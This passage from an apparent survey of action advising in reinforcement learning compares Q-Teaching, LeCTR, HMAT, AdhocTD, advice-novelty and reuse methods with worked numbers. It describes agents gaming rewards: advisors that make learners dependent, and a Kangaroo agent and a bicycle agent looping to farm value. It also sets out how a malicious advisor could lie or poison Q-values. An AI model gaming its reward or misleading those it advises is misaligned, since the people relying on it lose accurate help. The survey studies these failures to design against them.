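| Q-Teaching, reward uses the announced action | Yes | 2,062 | 3,222 |
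| Mistake correcting | Yes | 2,086 | 3,430 |
| Zimmer and colleagues' method | Yes | 2,145 | 3,218 |

For the weaker learner, having advice mattered more than its timing. Early advising added 425 points, and the best-timed advice added another 235. Timing mattered far more for the stronger learner, which gained 33 points from early advising and 350 from mistake correcting. For this learner, mistake correcting with a tuned threshold significantly outperformed every learned method. When the stronger learner did not announce its actions, no method was significantly better than giving no advice.

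Learning when to speak therefore did not clearly outperform a well-tuned rule, but it avoided the tuning. Q-Teaching also needed far fewer training episodes than Zimmer and colleagues' method, which had to watch all 1,000 learner episodes in each of 500 sessions, or 500,000 in total. Q-Teaching's sessions averaged between 18 and 42 episodes, for a total of at most 21,000. The version that used the announced action did worse than Fachantidis and colleagues had expected. They attribute this to its shifting reward, since the same advice in the same state earns less as the learner improves.

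### Learners that advise each other

Q-Teaching's advisor learns when to speak, but it always recommends its own best action. In a team, this can be the wrong advice even from an expert. *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim et al., 2019) demonstrates the problem with a five-round game in which two agents share a reward. The pair earns 1 if agent A picks the first action and agent B the second, 0.1 if they do the reverse, and nothing if they pick the same action. The best action is the first for an expert A and the second for an expert B, so if each recommends its own, they swap roles and earn 0.1.

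Omidshafiei and colleagues' method, LeCTR (Learning to Coordinate and Teach Reinforcement), trains two agents that are both still learning the task. Each agent has one policy for the task, one for asking for advice and one for giving it. An agent decides whether to ask based on its own observation and Q-values. When advising, it sees the other agent's observation and Q-values, along with its own Q-values for the same situation, and can recommend any of the learner's actions or give no advice. LeCTR therefore requires both agents to share their Q-values and report them truthfully, whereas Torrey and Taylor's advisor had no access to the learner's internal state.

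Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents learn the task from scratch while using their current advising policies. In the second, they improve those policies based on how well that learning went. The final version of LeCTR gives the asking and advising agents a reward of 1 if the learner's highest Q-value in its current situation exceeds a threshold after it learns from the advice, and 0 otherwise. This reward depends on how much task reward the learner expects rather than how much it gets. Omidshafiei and colleagues chose it because they expected the two to correlate, and they suggest that it worked best because a yes-or-no signal filters out noise.

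The 2019 experiments compared LeCTR with older methods in the five-round game and in two games where a pair of agents had to reach opposite goals, one set in a 17-square hallway and the other in a 17-by-5 room. In the five-round game, LeCTR reached a final value of 4.52, the maximum possible with later rewards discounted. Agents without advice averaged 2.75, and early advising, importance advising and mistake correcting all ended at 0.45, which is what a pair gets by swapping roles in every round. In the hallway, LeCTR scored 0.77, compared with 0.67 for importance advising and 0.56 without advice. In the room, the scores were 0.68, 0.57 and 0.42. Early advising scored zero in both of these games because the agents received so much advice that they rarely or never reached their goals together.

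LeCTR's advantage was greatest when the agents had different controls. In one variant of the room, a command that moved one agent up moved the other sideways or down. Importance advising and mistake correcting failed completely there because each advisor gave commands that suited its own controls, while LeCTR's advisors had learned which commands worked for the partner. In a rearranged version of the room, reusing advising policies trained earlier raised the area under the learning curve from 24 to 68, although both figures varied a great deal between runs.

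### Advising with goals instead of single moves

LeCTR measures the effect of each piece of advice by updating the learner immediately afterwards. This works for simple learners, but a learner with a deep neural network usually trains on batches that mix old and new experience, so the advisor can't tell which piece of advice caused an improvement. *Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that such learners did worse with LeCTR than with no advice, and proposed a method called HMAT (hierarchical multiagent teaching) to correct this.

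In HMAT, each agent has two levels. Every five steps, a manager picks a nearby point to aim for, and a worker makes the individual moves to reach it. The advisor addresses the manager, so it recommends target positions rather than single moves. It sees both agents' observations, the target each intends to set, the target it would choose in the learner's place, and both agents' estimates of how good those targets are. It also sees recent rewards and how much of the session remains. It then decides whether to speak and which position to recommend.

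To calculate the advisor's reward, Kim and colleagues let the advisor give advice for a whole episode, then make a temporary copy of the agents' policies. They update the copy using only the experience from that episode and let it practise without advice. The advisor's reward is the total reward the copy earns. In a separate check, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.946 between this reward and how close the learners' actions had come to those of trained experts.

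HMAT was tested on tasks in which two agents had to push a box together because neither could move it alone. In the first task, one agent already knew how to push the box to its target and the other knew nothing. In the second, there were two boxes and each agent had experience with a different one, so each could teach the other. Advice raised the area under the learning curve from 427 to 458 with one box and from 4,288 to 5,032 with two. These totals count the practice episodes that HMAT used to evaluate its advice.

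Much of the improvement came from the two-level design rather than from advice. Without any advice, adding a manager and a worker raised the area from 148 to 427 in the first task and from 1,833 to 4,288 in the second. In the first task, advice sped up learning but made no significant difference to the final score. The advising skill did transfer, though. An advisor helped a learner it had not trained with (400 against 369 without advice), and one trained on pushing a box to the left helped an agent learn to push it to the right (414 against 363).

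### The reward defines the advisor's intention

A trained advisor's intention is set by the reward its designer chooses, whereas a person's may be hard to discover. Q-Teaching, LeCTR and HMAT build the assumption that the advisor means to help into that reward. Q-Teaching rewards the advisor for improving on the learner's likely action, LeCTR rewards it when the learner comes to expect more reward, and HMAT rewards it for how well the team performs alone after learning from the advice. LeCTR also trains every advising policy on the sum of both agents' advising rewards, which Omidshafiei and colleagues say is meant "to induce cooperation".

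Small changes to that choice can change the advisor's behaviour, even when the designer still means well. In one experiment, Omidshafiei and colleagues gave the advisors the task reward that the team earned while following their advice. The team's score rose during training, but the agents did badly when they then had to act alone. The learners had come to depend on the advisors, which had learned to dictate the best action every time. This earned the advisors the most reward, and nothing in the reward encouraged them to make the learners independent.

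Even rewards designed to encourage the learner's progress can produce poor advisors. When Omidshafiei and colleagues used Q-Teaching's reward in LeCTR, the team still reached 4.52 in the five-round game but averaged only 0.21 in the hallway and 0.20 in the room. Rewarding advisors directly for the improvement in the team's expected score gave 0.25 and 0.11. All four hallway and room results are below the averages for agents with no advice, although they varied widely between trials. Without a penalty for communication, both agents in the hallway advised each other, but when each piece of advice carried a penalty of 0.5, one gave nearly all the advice and the other mostly stayed silent.

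The same methods would train an advisor to hinder the learner if it were rewarded for doing so. The damage it could do depends on which messages it can send. If the reward in Q-Teaching changed sign, the advisor would lose points for useful advice and earn zero for silence, so it would learn to stay silent when advice would help. It could not mislead the learner, because it can only recommend its own best action. A LeCTR advisor can recommend any of the learner's actions. If it were rewarded when the learner failed, it could learn to recommend the worst action in the states where that did the most harm, and seeing the learner's Q-values would help it find those states. A reward based on the advisor's own score would make it self-interested.

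Torrey and Taylor's rules don't reward the advisor for advising, so its intention comes from its Q-values. Their advisors had trained on the same game as the learners, and Fachantidis and colleagues explicitly assume that all agents in the task have the same rewards and goals. An advisor that had learned only to be fast would break that assumption. Where the shortest route crosses the carpet that the robot's owner wants it to avoid, and the way round is long, the advisor's Q-values are far apart, so importance advising would make it give advice at the squares where its goal and the owner's conflict most.

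Not all experiments with artificial advisors vary the advisor's goal. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026), the advisor has only two settings: how often it gives advice and how accurate that advice is.

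## Deciding when the learner should ask

An advisor that decides when to give advice has to watch the learner at every step, and it still can't see what the learner has already learned. Under importance advising, it will keep sending "forward" at a junction the robot learned to handle long ago, because the gap between the advisor's own Q-values there never changes. The learner can check how often it has visited a square, and how settled its Q-values are, without sending a message.

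A learner should ask for advice when its own choice is probably wrong, the mistake would greatly reduce its return, and the advisor would choose better. The learner can judge from its own experience whether it is likely to be wrong. To estimate how much a mistake would matter, it has to rely on Q-values that are still inaccurate early in training, and to judge whether the advisor would choose better, it needs to know something about the advisor. Most methods estimate only how likely the learner is to be wrong and assume the advisor is competent.

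### Requests that the advisor can decline

*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) divides the decision about when to give advice between the learner and the advisor. The scheme is meant for human advisors, such as the driver of a partly autonomous car, who can't be expected to monitor every decision. The learner asks for attention, and the advisor looks at the state and decides whether to give advice. After giving advice, the advisor keeps watching until the learner no longer needs help, then stops watching until the next request.

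They tried three rules for asking, two of which use the gap between the learner's highest and lowest Q-values. Under Clouse's 1996 rule, the learner asks when this gap is small. Under Ask Important, it asks when the gap is large, because the choice then seems to matter. In the corridor from the previous section, a robot with accurate Q-values would ask under Clouse's rule on the open floor, where any of the three moves will do, and under Ask Important at the junction. Under the third rule, the learner asks when the current state is unusually far from the most similar state it has met before.

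Amir and colleagues tested these rules in 2016 on Pac-Man learners that had already practised alone for 100 episodes. When the learner alone decided when to ask, all three rules beat learning without advice, but none matched mistake correcting, in which the advisor watches continuously. After 200 episodes of advising, mistake correcting gave an average score of 3,056, against 2,688 for the next best rule. But mistake correcting required the advisor to examine 72,382 states, compared with 6,359 under the most demanding of the three asking rules.

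Combining Ask Important with mistake correcting produced about the same scores, and the advisor examined 64,711 states, 11% fewer. The budget lasted 140 episodes instead of 90. This longer period would suit the driver, who is in the car anyway, better than an expert who has come to a laboratory to train a robot. When Amir and colleagues replaced the learner's requests with coin flips, scores fell and the advisor examined more states, so even a beginner's rough sense of importance was useful. The other two asking rules did worse than the coin flips. They rarely chose states that the advisor considered important, so it usually declined to help.

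The joint rule saved the advisor more work when the learner already knew more. It spared the advisor from checking about 92,000 states when the learner had practiced for 300 episodes, compared with about 7,700 after 100 episodes, though the better learner also had less to gain from advice. Amir and colleagues expect importance to be a poor guide in tasks where the learner can easily undo its mistakes, such as mapping new territory, and think rules based on uncertainty or unfamiliarity would work better there.

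### Teammates that ask and answer

Amir and colleagues' advisor was an expert with a fixed policy. *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Da Silva, Glatt and Costa, 2017) extended joint requests to teams in which every agent is still learning. In its method, AdhocTD, any agent can receive advice at one step and give it at the next. Each agent has separate budgets for receiving and giving advice.

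An agent that reaches a state first decides at random, with probability P_ask, whether to broadcast a request to every teammate within reach. Each teammate that receives it decides with probability P_give whether to answer with the action its own policy recommends. If several answer, the learner takes a majority vote and carries out the winning action. If nobody answers, it explores as usual and its budget stays the same. The two probabilities are:

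P_ask(s) = (1 + υₐ)^(−√n)

P_give(s) = 1 − (1 + υ_g)^(−√n × I(s))

Here n is the number of times the agent making the decision has visited the state, I(s) is the state's importance according to that agent's Q-values, and υₐ and υ_g are constants that the designer sets. The table uses the values from the 2017 experiments, υₐ = 0.5 and υ_g = 1.5.

| Visits to the state | Chance of asking | Chance of answering if I(s) = 0.5 | Chance of answering if I(s) = 0.05 |
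|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 37% | 4% |
| 9 | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 99% | 37% |

An agent that has visited a state once will usually ask, and a teammate with 100 visits will almost certainly answer if it estimates that the choice of action matters. Beginners seldom answer, partly because their Q-values are still close together. For agents that don't use Q-values, da Silva, Glatt and Costa propose AdhocVisit, which replaces √n × I(s) with the base-2 logarithm of the visit count n, so an agent with a single visit never answers.

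They tested both versions on a simulated robot soccer task where three agents tried to score against a goalkeeper using the strategy of the 2012 RoboCup simulation champions. Each agent gained 1 point for a goal and lost 1 if the ball went to the goalkeeper or off the field. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with budgets of 1,000 for asking for advice and 1,000 for giving it. An agent could ask only once per episode in each state. Results were averaged over 50 runs.

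When all three agents started from scratch, the AdhocTD team scored in a significantly higher share of attempts than a team without advice from about episode 1,400, and it used less than 40% of its budget. AdhocVisit was significantly better than no advice only between episodes 1,400 and 1,900 and again after 4,000. Importance advising, with each agent assigned to advise another, used its whole budget between about episodes 100 and 750 and did worse than no advice during that time. Its advisors were also beginners, so the gaps between their Q-values were mostly noise. Letting agents announce their intended actions made importance advising worse, because the budget lasted longer and the agents received more misleading advice. The same change let AdhocTD reach its usual performance with less advice.

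Da Silva, Glatt and Costa also tried a team with one agent that had trained beforehand. Importance advising still hurt the team early on, because the two beginners kept giving poor advice alongside the expert. AdhocTD was never significantly worse than no advice, and was better after about 1,300 episodes. *Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still introduces advising with AdhocTD's two formulas, then changes what the agents send and how they use it.

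### Measuring doubt in a neural network

Visit counts work when the learner keeps its values in a table, but a robot that sees through a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so nearly every state would have a count of one. Learners that use neural networks need a substitute, and researchers have tried novelty, similarity and disagreement between estimates.

A learner can ask for advice when its own value estimates disagree. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) give one network five output heads that each estimate every Q-value separately. The heads start from different random weights, so they disagree about unfamiliar states and converge as the learner gains experience. The learner's uncertainty is the variance of the five estimates for each action, averaged over the actions. Suppose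 the heads value a move at −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The variance is 0.23, and if the variances for the other moves are similar, the learner's uncertainty exceeds the threshold of 0.11 and it asks. Once the estimates are evenly spaced between 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.005 and it no longer asks. The heads can agree even where outcomes remain random, as on a slippery square, because they estimate the average result. Neither more practice nor advice would help the learner much there.

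In the 2020 experiments, this method, known as RCMP, tied with importance advising in a small grid world while using less advice. In the video game Pong, with a threshold of 0.1, it beat importance advising, randomly timed advice and no advice. Neither test compared it with early advising.

*Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) replaced AdhocTD's visit count with random network distillation, which measures how new a state is to an agent. It uses two extra networks with random starting weights. One stays fixed, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's output on the states the agent trains on. The remaining error is small for familiar kinds of state and large for new ones. An agent asks for advice when its error for a state is above 10, and a teammate may answer if its own error for that state is below 3.

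In 2019 they tested this with three agents that had to cover three landmarks on a 10-by-10 grid. When each agent had trained on a different layout of the grid, advice raised the team's final score from 0.86 to 0.89 of the maximum. When one agent was a novice and the other two had different amounts of training on the same kind of layout, advice made almost no difference. They compared these teams with a team that received no advice, so the results don't show whether novelty was a better guide than asking early.

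The same researchers made that comparison in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020), using simplified versions of five Atari games. Their new method, advice novelty, updates the second network only on states in which the learner has received advice. The probability of asking is the error divided by a threshold, capped at 1, and they tuned the threshold for each game between 0.001 and 0.05. With a budget of 50,000 pieces of advice over 1.5 million steps, the learner's final score was on average 20% higher than with early advising. The gain was 17% with ordinary state novelty, 10% with a measure of uncertainty, and 6% when the learner asked at random on half of all steps.

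With a budget of 250,000, random asking came close to the best method (16% against 17% for advice novelty) and produced faster learning on average. Much of the advantage over early advising therefore came from spreading requests out, which lets the learner try its own actions in between. Choosing the right moments to ask mattered less when advice was plentiful.

*Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate network to summarise each state as a list of numbers by predicting the next state's summary from the current state and the chosen action. Its method, A7, compares the current summary with the average of all earlier ones. The learner asks for advice if the result is higher than 70% of the last 200 results, so no threshold has to be chosen for each game. Wei and colleagues call the result a distance,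 which would mean that the learner asks in unusual states, but their printed formula gives higher values for similar states.

Experiments in 2023 compared A7 with the earlier methods on two simple tasks and six Atari games. The table gives the area under the learning curve, averaged over five runs, with a budget of 5,000 for the simple tasks and 25,000 for the Atari games.

| Task | No advice | Early advising | RCMP | Advice novelty | A7 |
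|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| LunarLander | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Freeway | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Qbert | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Seaquest | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Pong | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Enduro | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Space Invaders | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

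RCMP beat early advising on three of the eight tasks. Advice novelty beat it only on Qbert, where early advising did worse than no advice. The gains from the simplified games did not carry over, although the threshold for advice novelty needs tuning and Wei and colleagues may not have found the best one. A7 was ahead on every task, but it also reuses stored advice and gives the learner a bonus for following it. Removing either the similarity rule or the reuse and bonus lowered performance, so better timing explains only part of A7's lead in the table.

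### When the learner misjudges its own need

All these signals fall as the learner gains experience, even if it has learned the wrong thing. In the earlier example, an advisor taught a robot to take three moves to reach a charger from the square next to it. After 400 visits to that square, AdhocTD's formula gives the robot a 0.03% chance of asking for advice. Several heads can also agree on the same wrong value if the learner has never tried the better action.

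*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* demonstrated the problem in 2020 with an advisor that arrived late. Learners practised alone on a 9-by-9 grid for 25,000 steps, and then an advisor that knew the shortest route became available for the remaining 75,000. Learners that used uncertainty or state novelty to decide when to ask had already settled on poor policies and failed to learn from the advisor. Advice novelty succeeded because it doesn't fall when the learner practises alone. However, it falls after any advice, good or bad, so a learner that has received wrong advice in a state becomes less likely to ask about that state again.

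Amir and colleagues found a similar blind spot in 2016. They trained Pac-Man learners in a maze without power pellets, which let Pac-Man eat ghosts, and then added the pellets. Without advice, the learners never discovered what the pellets were for, because they had already learned to give them little weight. Advised learners improved quickly. The unfamiliarity rule did better here than in the ordinary game because states near a pellet were new to the learner.

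A beginner has the opposite problem, because it is unsure everywhere. The robot on the four-by-four grid has fifteen squares to learn and a budget of 20 pieces of advice. Under AdhocTD's formula, it asks with probability 67% on its first visit to a square and 56% on its second. If somebody always answers, it will have used about 18 pieces of advice by the time it has visited every square twice, which is in effect early advising.

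Ye and colleagues reduce this problem by making the chance of asking depend on the budget as well. They multiply 1/√n by the square root of the fraction of the budget that remains. In a state it has visited nine times, the learner asks 33% of the time with a full budget and 17% of the time with a quarter left. It never asks in a state before visiting it a minimum number of times. A7 spreads requests more crudely. Its threshold is relative to recent states, so the learner asks on roughly three steps in ten, however much it has learned, until the budget runs out.

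An advice budget that is too large can also hurt learning. In the 2020 grid experiments, performance collapsed under early advising when the budget covered half of all training steps, because the learner had too little practice with its own policy. Methods that measured the learner's need for advice held back some of the budget and suffered less. Their settings still had to suit the task, and İlhan's later thesis, *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning via Action Advising*, proposes tuning them automatically during learning.

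### Putting a price on each request

None of these signals measures whether the advisor's answer is likely to be good. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) includes the advisor's reliability in the decision to ask. It treats asking as one more action the agent can take, with a penalty or a limit on its use. The agent already has a model of the task to plan with, so it learns only how reliable the advisor is. It starts by assigning a probability to each of five kinds of advisor, from one that suggests moves at random to one that nearly always suggests the best move, and updates these probabilities after each suggestion. It asks when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty, much as Shihab and colleagues' system does.

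In a pursuit game called Tag, asking used up a turn while the target kept moving. An agent that never asked scored −10.77 per round. With a random advisor, the adaptive agent soon stopped asking, averaging 0.33 requests per round, and scored −11.28. With the same random advisor, an agent that assumed the advisor was good asked 21.57 times per round and scored −15.01. With the best advisor, the adaptive agent asked about three times per round and scored −7.06. Compared with never asking, it gained 3.71 points with the best advisor and lost only 0.51 with the random one.

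A second version of the agent allowed for changes in the advisor's quality. It adjusted faster when the advisor got worse, but with a random advisor it kept checking for improvement, making 5.75 requests per round and scoring −12.64.

A penalty for asking can also prevent the agent from finding out that an advisor is good. In RockSample, a task where an agent must work out which rocks are worth collecting, each request reduced the agent's score by 1 point. The adaptive agents never asked, even when the best advisor was available, because their starting beliefs did not justify the penalty. With that advisor, an agent that assumed the advisor was good earned 11.8 points, compared with 10.2 for one that never asked. Asmar and Kochenderfer support their method with simulations and do not prove a limit on how much a mistaken starting belief can reduce the agent's score.

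### What a request gives away

Asmar and Kochenderfer assume that the advisor shares the agent's goal, and da Silva, Glatt and Costa assume a cooperative team with compatible rewards. Both assumptions matter more when the learner decides when to ask, because the advisor can see from each request where the learner is unsure. An honest advisor can use this information to save its advice budget, but a malicious one can use it to lie only where the learner knows too little to detect the lie.

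An AdhocTD learner broadcasts this information to every teammate in range and follows the action that wins the vote. The vote offers little protection against an attacker early on, when honest teammates mostly stay silent. Suppose two honest teammates have each visited a state once and see a gap of 0.05 between their Q-values. There is a 91% chance that both stay silent, so an attacker that answers every request would usually cast the only vote. AdhocTD does collapse under attack, as the section on malicious advisors describes. Da Silva, Glatt and Costa wrote in 2017 that using their method among self-interested agents would require a way to judge whom to trust or to argue over advice, and they left both out of scope.

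## Choosing what to send and how the learner uses it

An AdhocTD learner follows each piece of advice for one move and then forgets it. If the robot crosses a square a hundred times and a teammate says "right" only on the first crossing, the robot gets no help on the other 99. Advice can affect more moves if the advisor sends more than a single action or if the learner keeps what it receives, but either change also lets mistaken advice affect more moves.

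### What a message can contain

| Message | Example | What the two sides need | What one wrong message can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | "Right" | The same set of actions | Cause one bad move, if the learner uses it once |
| A probability for each action | Right 70%, the others 10% each | The same actions, and a learner that chooses by probability | Make a bad move more likely, or force it at 100% |
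| A Q-value | "Right is worth 8.9" | Similar rewards, matching states, and Q-values on both sides | Mislead the learner on that square and on the squares that lead to it |
| An action with an explanation | "Right, because there are stairs on the left" | The same actions and shared terms for describing a state | Cause a bad move wherever the explanation applies |

Richer messages require the advisor and learner to have more in common. A person can tell a robot to go right, and can usually explain why, but has no Q-values to send.

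### Obeying once, or mixing advice into the policy

A learner that follows a bad suggestion once makes one bad move, and the ordinary Q-learning update adjusts its value estimate for that action based on the result. But *Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* warns that always following suggestions can keep a team from exploring better states, especially early in learning.

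Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019), in *The Actor-Advisor*, let the learner weigh advice against its own policy. Their learner uses a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and makes an action more likely after it leads to a high total reward. The advisor sends a probability for each action. The learner multiplies these by its own probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

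π(a) = π_L(a) × π_E(a) / Σ π_L(b) × π_E(b)

Here π_L is the learner's own policy, π_E is the advice, and the sum runs over all actions b. The learner draws its action a from the mixture π, and its update reduces −R × log π(a), where R is the total discounted reward that followed. Ordinary policy-gradient learning can fail when something else overrides the learner's choice, because the action no longer comes from the policy being updated. Plisnier and colleagues avoid this by computing the update from the mixture.

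Suppose the advisor gives "right" a probability of 70% and the other three moves 10% each. A beginner that gives every move 25% will go right 70% of the time. If "right" is in fact a poor move, the learner may eventually give it 2%, "down" 90% and the other two 4% each. With the same advice, it will then go right only 12.5% of the time and down about 80%. If the advisor had given "right" 100%, the learner would go right every time, whatever it had learned. It would also learn nothing on that square, because changing its own probabilities could not alter the mixture and the update would be zero.

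Plisnier and colleagues see such absolute advice as a way to enforce safety rules, for example by turning a robot away from the edge of a table. They also used it for a simple hint that turned the robot to line up with its charger. When advice might be wrong, they suggest softening it. In one 2019 experiment, an agent that had learned to cross a five-room grid advised a new agent on the same grid with two doors moved. They added 1 to each of the advisor's probabilities, which gave weights between 1 and 2, so the advice could at most double the odds of one move against another. The new agent learned much faster than one without advice. Moving the old agent to the new grid and continuing its training worked poorly, because its learned behavior was very hard to change.

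### Writing advice into the Q-values

A learner that is told only which action to take must still work out what the action is worth. In the first section's example, the entry next to the charger took 22 visits to rise from 0 to above 9. An advisor that sends the Q-value can make most of those visits unnecessary.

Zhu, Leung and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to teams in *A Q-values Sharing Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning under Budget Constraint*. An agent in a state it has rarely visited asks its teammates for help. A teammate answers only if it has updated its highest Q-value for that state many more times than the asker has updated its own. It sends only that value, which also identifies its preferred action. Each agent has one budget for asking and another for answering. In experiments, the scheme outperformed earlier advising methods on a pursuit game, simulated robot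 soccer and a task in which agents spread out to cover landmarks. The scheme requires teammates that all learn Q-values and have similar rewards, and it works best when they are interchangeable.

The learner also has to combine the value it receives with its own. Suppose its entry is 0 after one update, and a teammate sends 8.9 after 40 updates. Replacing the entry gives 8.9. A plain average gives 4.45, because it gives the learner's one update as much weight as the teammate's 40. Weighting each value by its number of updates gives 8.68.

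Replacement is the fastest of these when the number is right, but the most dangerous when it is wrong. Suppose the robot is just left of the charger and has learned that "right" is worth 10. A message then replaces its entry for "down", whose correct value is 7.91, with 50. The robot will now go down every time, and with a learning rate of 0.1 it needs at least 29 visits before the entry falls below 10. The error also spreads, because Q-learning values a move by the best entry on the square it leads to. Moving here from a neighbouring square now appears to be worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 = 44.9. Advice that only names an action cannot distort the table in this way, and the section on malicious advisors describes attacks that exploit the difference.

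Ordinary learning can correct a number that the learner writes into its table once, but not one that it writes in again at every visit.

### Why an agent climbed down a ladder to climb up again

Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby at the top. They removed the game's enemies and gave the agent a sensible rule, to go up whenever it was on a ladder. The agent began climbing down ladders so that it could climb up them again.

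In their method, advice raises the Q-value of the advised action. After the ordinary update, the learner checks whether that action beats every other action in the state by at least a margin δ. If it doesn't, the learner raises it until it does:

Q(s, advised) ← max [ Q(s, advised), highest other Q(s, a) + δ ]

A simplified version of the game reproduces the loop. The learner distinguishes only two situations, "on the ladder" and "on the upper platform". Each move carries a penalty of 0.1, the discount factor is 0.9, and walking on from the platform to the baby is worth 10. Without advice, going up from the ladder is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.9. Going down a rung leaves the learner on the ladder, so it is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 8.9 = 7.91, and the learner would go up even without advice.

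With a margin of 2, "up" must exceed "down" by 2, so the learner raises "up" from 8.9 to 9.91. But "down" leads to a state on the ladder where the best action now appears to be worth 9.91, so "down" rises to −0.1 + 0.9 × 9.91 = 8.82. "Up" must then rise to 10.82, which raises "down" again. Both values keep rising until "up" reaches 19 and "down" reaches 17. From the platform, stepping back onto the ladder also appears to be worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 19 = 17, compared with 10 for walking on to the baby, so the agent repeatedly steps down and climbs back up.

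The figure of 19 is the discounted total an agent would earn by collecting 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 points per move forever. The margin has become a reward for being on a ladder, although the game gives none. The agent loses 0.1 on every move, but those losses never bring the value down because the learner restores the margin each time it climbs. In this example, a margin of 0.5 would have changed nothing, because the value of "up" already exceeded that of "down" by 0.99, but any margin above about 1.22 produces the loop.

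The measured harm was smaller than the story suggests. Golivand and colleagues checked the finished policies against three rules that GPT-5 had written for the game. With the ladder rule alone, the agent satisfied all three, as it did with no advice. When the researchers combined the ladder rule with extra rewards of their own, the agent satisfied only two. They concluded that in a simple task, giving no advice is often better than risking a misleading rule.

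### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards have caused loops like this before. In a well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the extra reward and identified a form that avoids them. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to every move from s to s′ the reward

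F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent gains extra reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the potential is 5 on the platform, 4 on the ladder, and 0 at the end of the game. Stepping down from the platform adds 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4, and climbing back adds 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5. An agent that walks straight to the baby receives 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 in extra reward. If it first steps down and climbs back, its discounted total is −1.4 + 0.45 − 4.05, which is also −5.

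The totals match because the agent gains each state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same for every route, so the extra rewards cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward between states can guarantee this for every task.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that giving a Q-learner this extra reward affects its behavior in the same way as adding Φ(s) to every initial Q-value in state s. This holds for any learner that chooses actions by the differences between its Q-values, including an ε-greedy one. The advisor's opinion of which states are good therefore acts as a starting guess that the learner can correct from experience.

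A wrong guess can still waste a lot of time. Wiewiora notes that when starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. Torrey and Taylor chose low starting values on purpose, but their learners had a competent advisor. Potentials also rate places rather than actions, so an advisor that knows only "go up on ladders" must first restate that as "high places are better".

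### Storing advice and repeating it

A learner can also leave its Q-values alone and simply remember the advice. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, give the example of a soccer coach who tells a beginner where to aim. The beginner may miss by chance, and one attempt is too few to show that the coach was right. They added a memory of advised states and actions to AdhocTD and tried three rules for repeating the stored action:

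- **Q-change:** repeat the action as long as the last use raised its Q-value by more than a threshold.
- **Reuse budget:** repeat it a fixed number of times, L.
- **Decay:** repeat it with probability ρ^m, where m is the number of times the learner has already repeated it.

The chance of repeating the action falls to 10% after 22 uses with ρ = 0.9, and after about 230 uses with ρ = 0.99. New advice replaces the stored action and resets the count. All reuse stops once the learner has used up its budget for asking.

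The table gives the 2020 results for a version of the game Mario, in which an advisor with a fixed policy helped one learner over 50,000 episodes. The scores are averages over 30 runs.

| Rule | First episode | End of training | Whole of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | −413 | 1,516 | 1,286 |
| Advice used once | −12 | 1,388 | 1,239 |
| Q-change, threshold 0 | 50 | 1,519 | 1,362 |
| Reuse budget, L = 5 | 722 | 1,662 | 1,538 |
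| Reuse budget, L = 100 | 1,337 | 1,584 | 1,426 |
| Decay, ρ = 0.9 | 1,083 | 1,644 | 1,520 |
| Decay, ρ = 0.99 | 1,722 | 1,540 | 1,418 |

A learner that repeated each suggestion up to 100 times began with nearly twice the score of one that repeated it five times, but ended with a lower score. A learner that used each suggestion only once did slightly worse overall than one that received no advice.

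When the advisors were also beginners, reusing advice for a long time could hurt the team's performance. In simulated soccer with three agents learning together, by the end of training the team scored in 74.1% of test episodes without advice, 79.1% with ρ = 0.8, and 71.5% with ρ = 0.99. But the best setting depended on the task. In a pursuit game with four beginners, ρ = 0.99 was the best value tried, cutting the final time to catch the prey from 315 steps without advice to 206.

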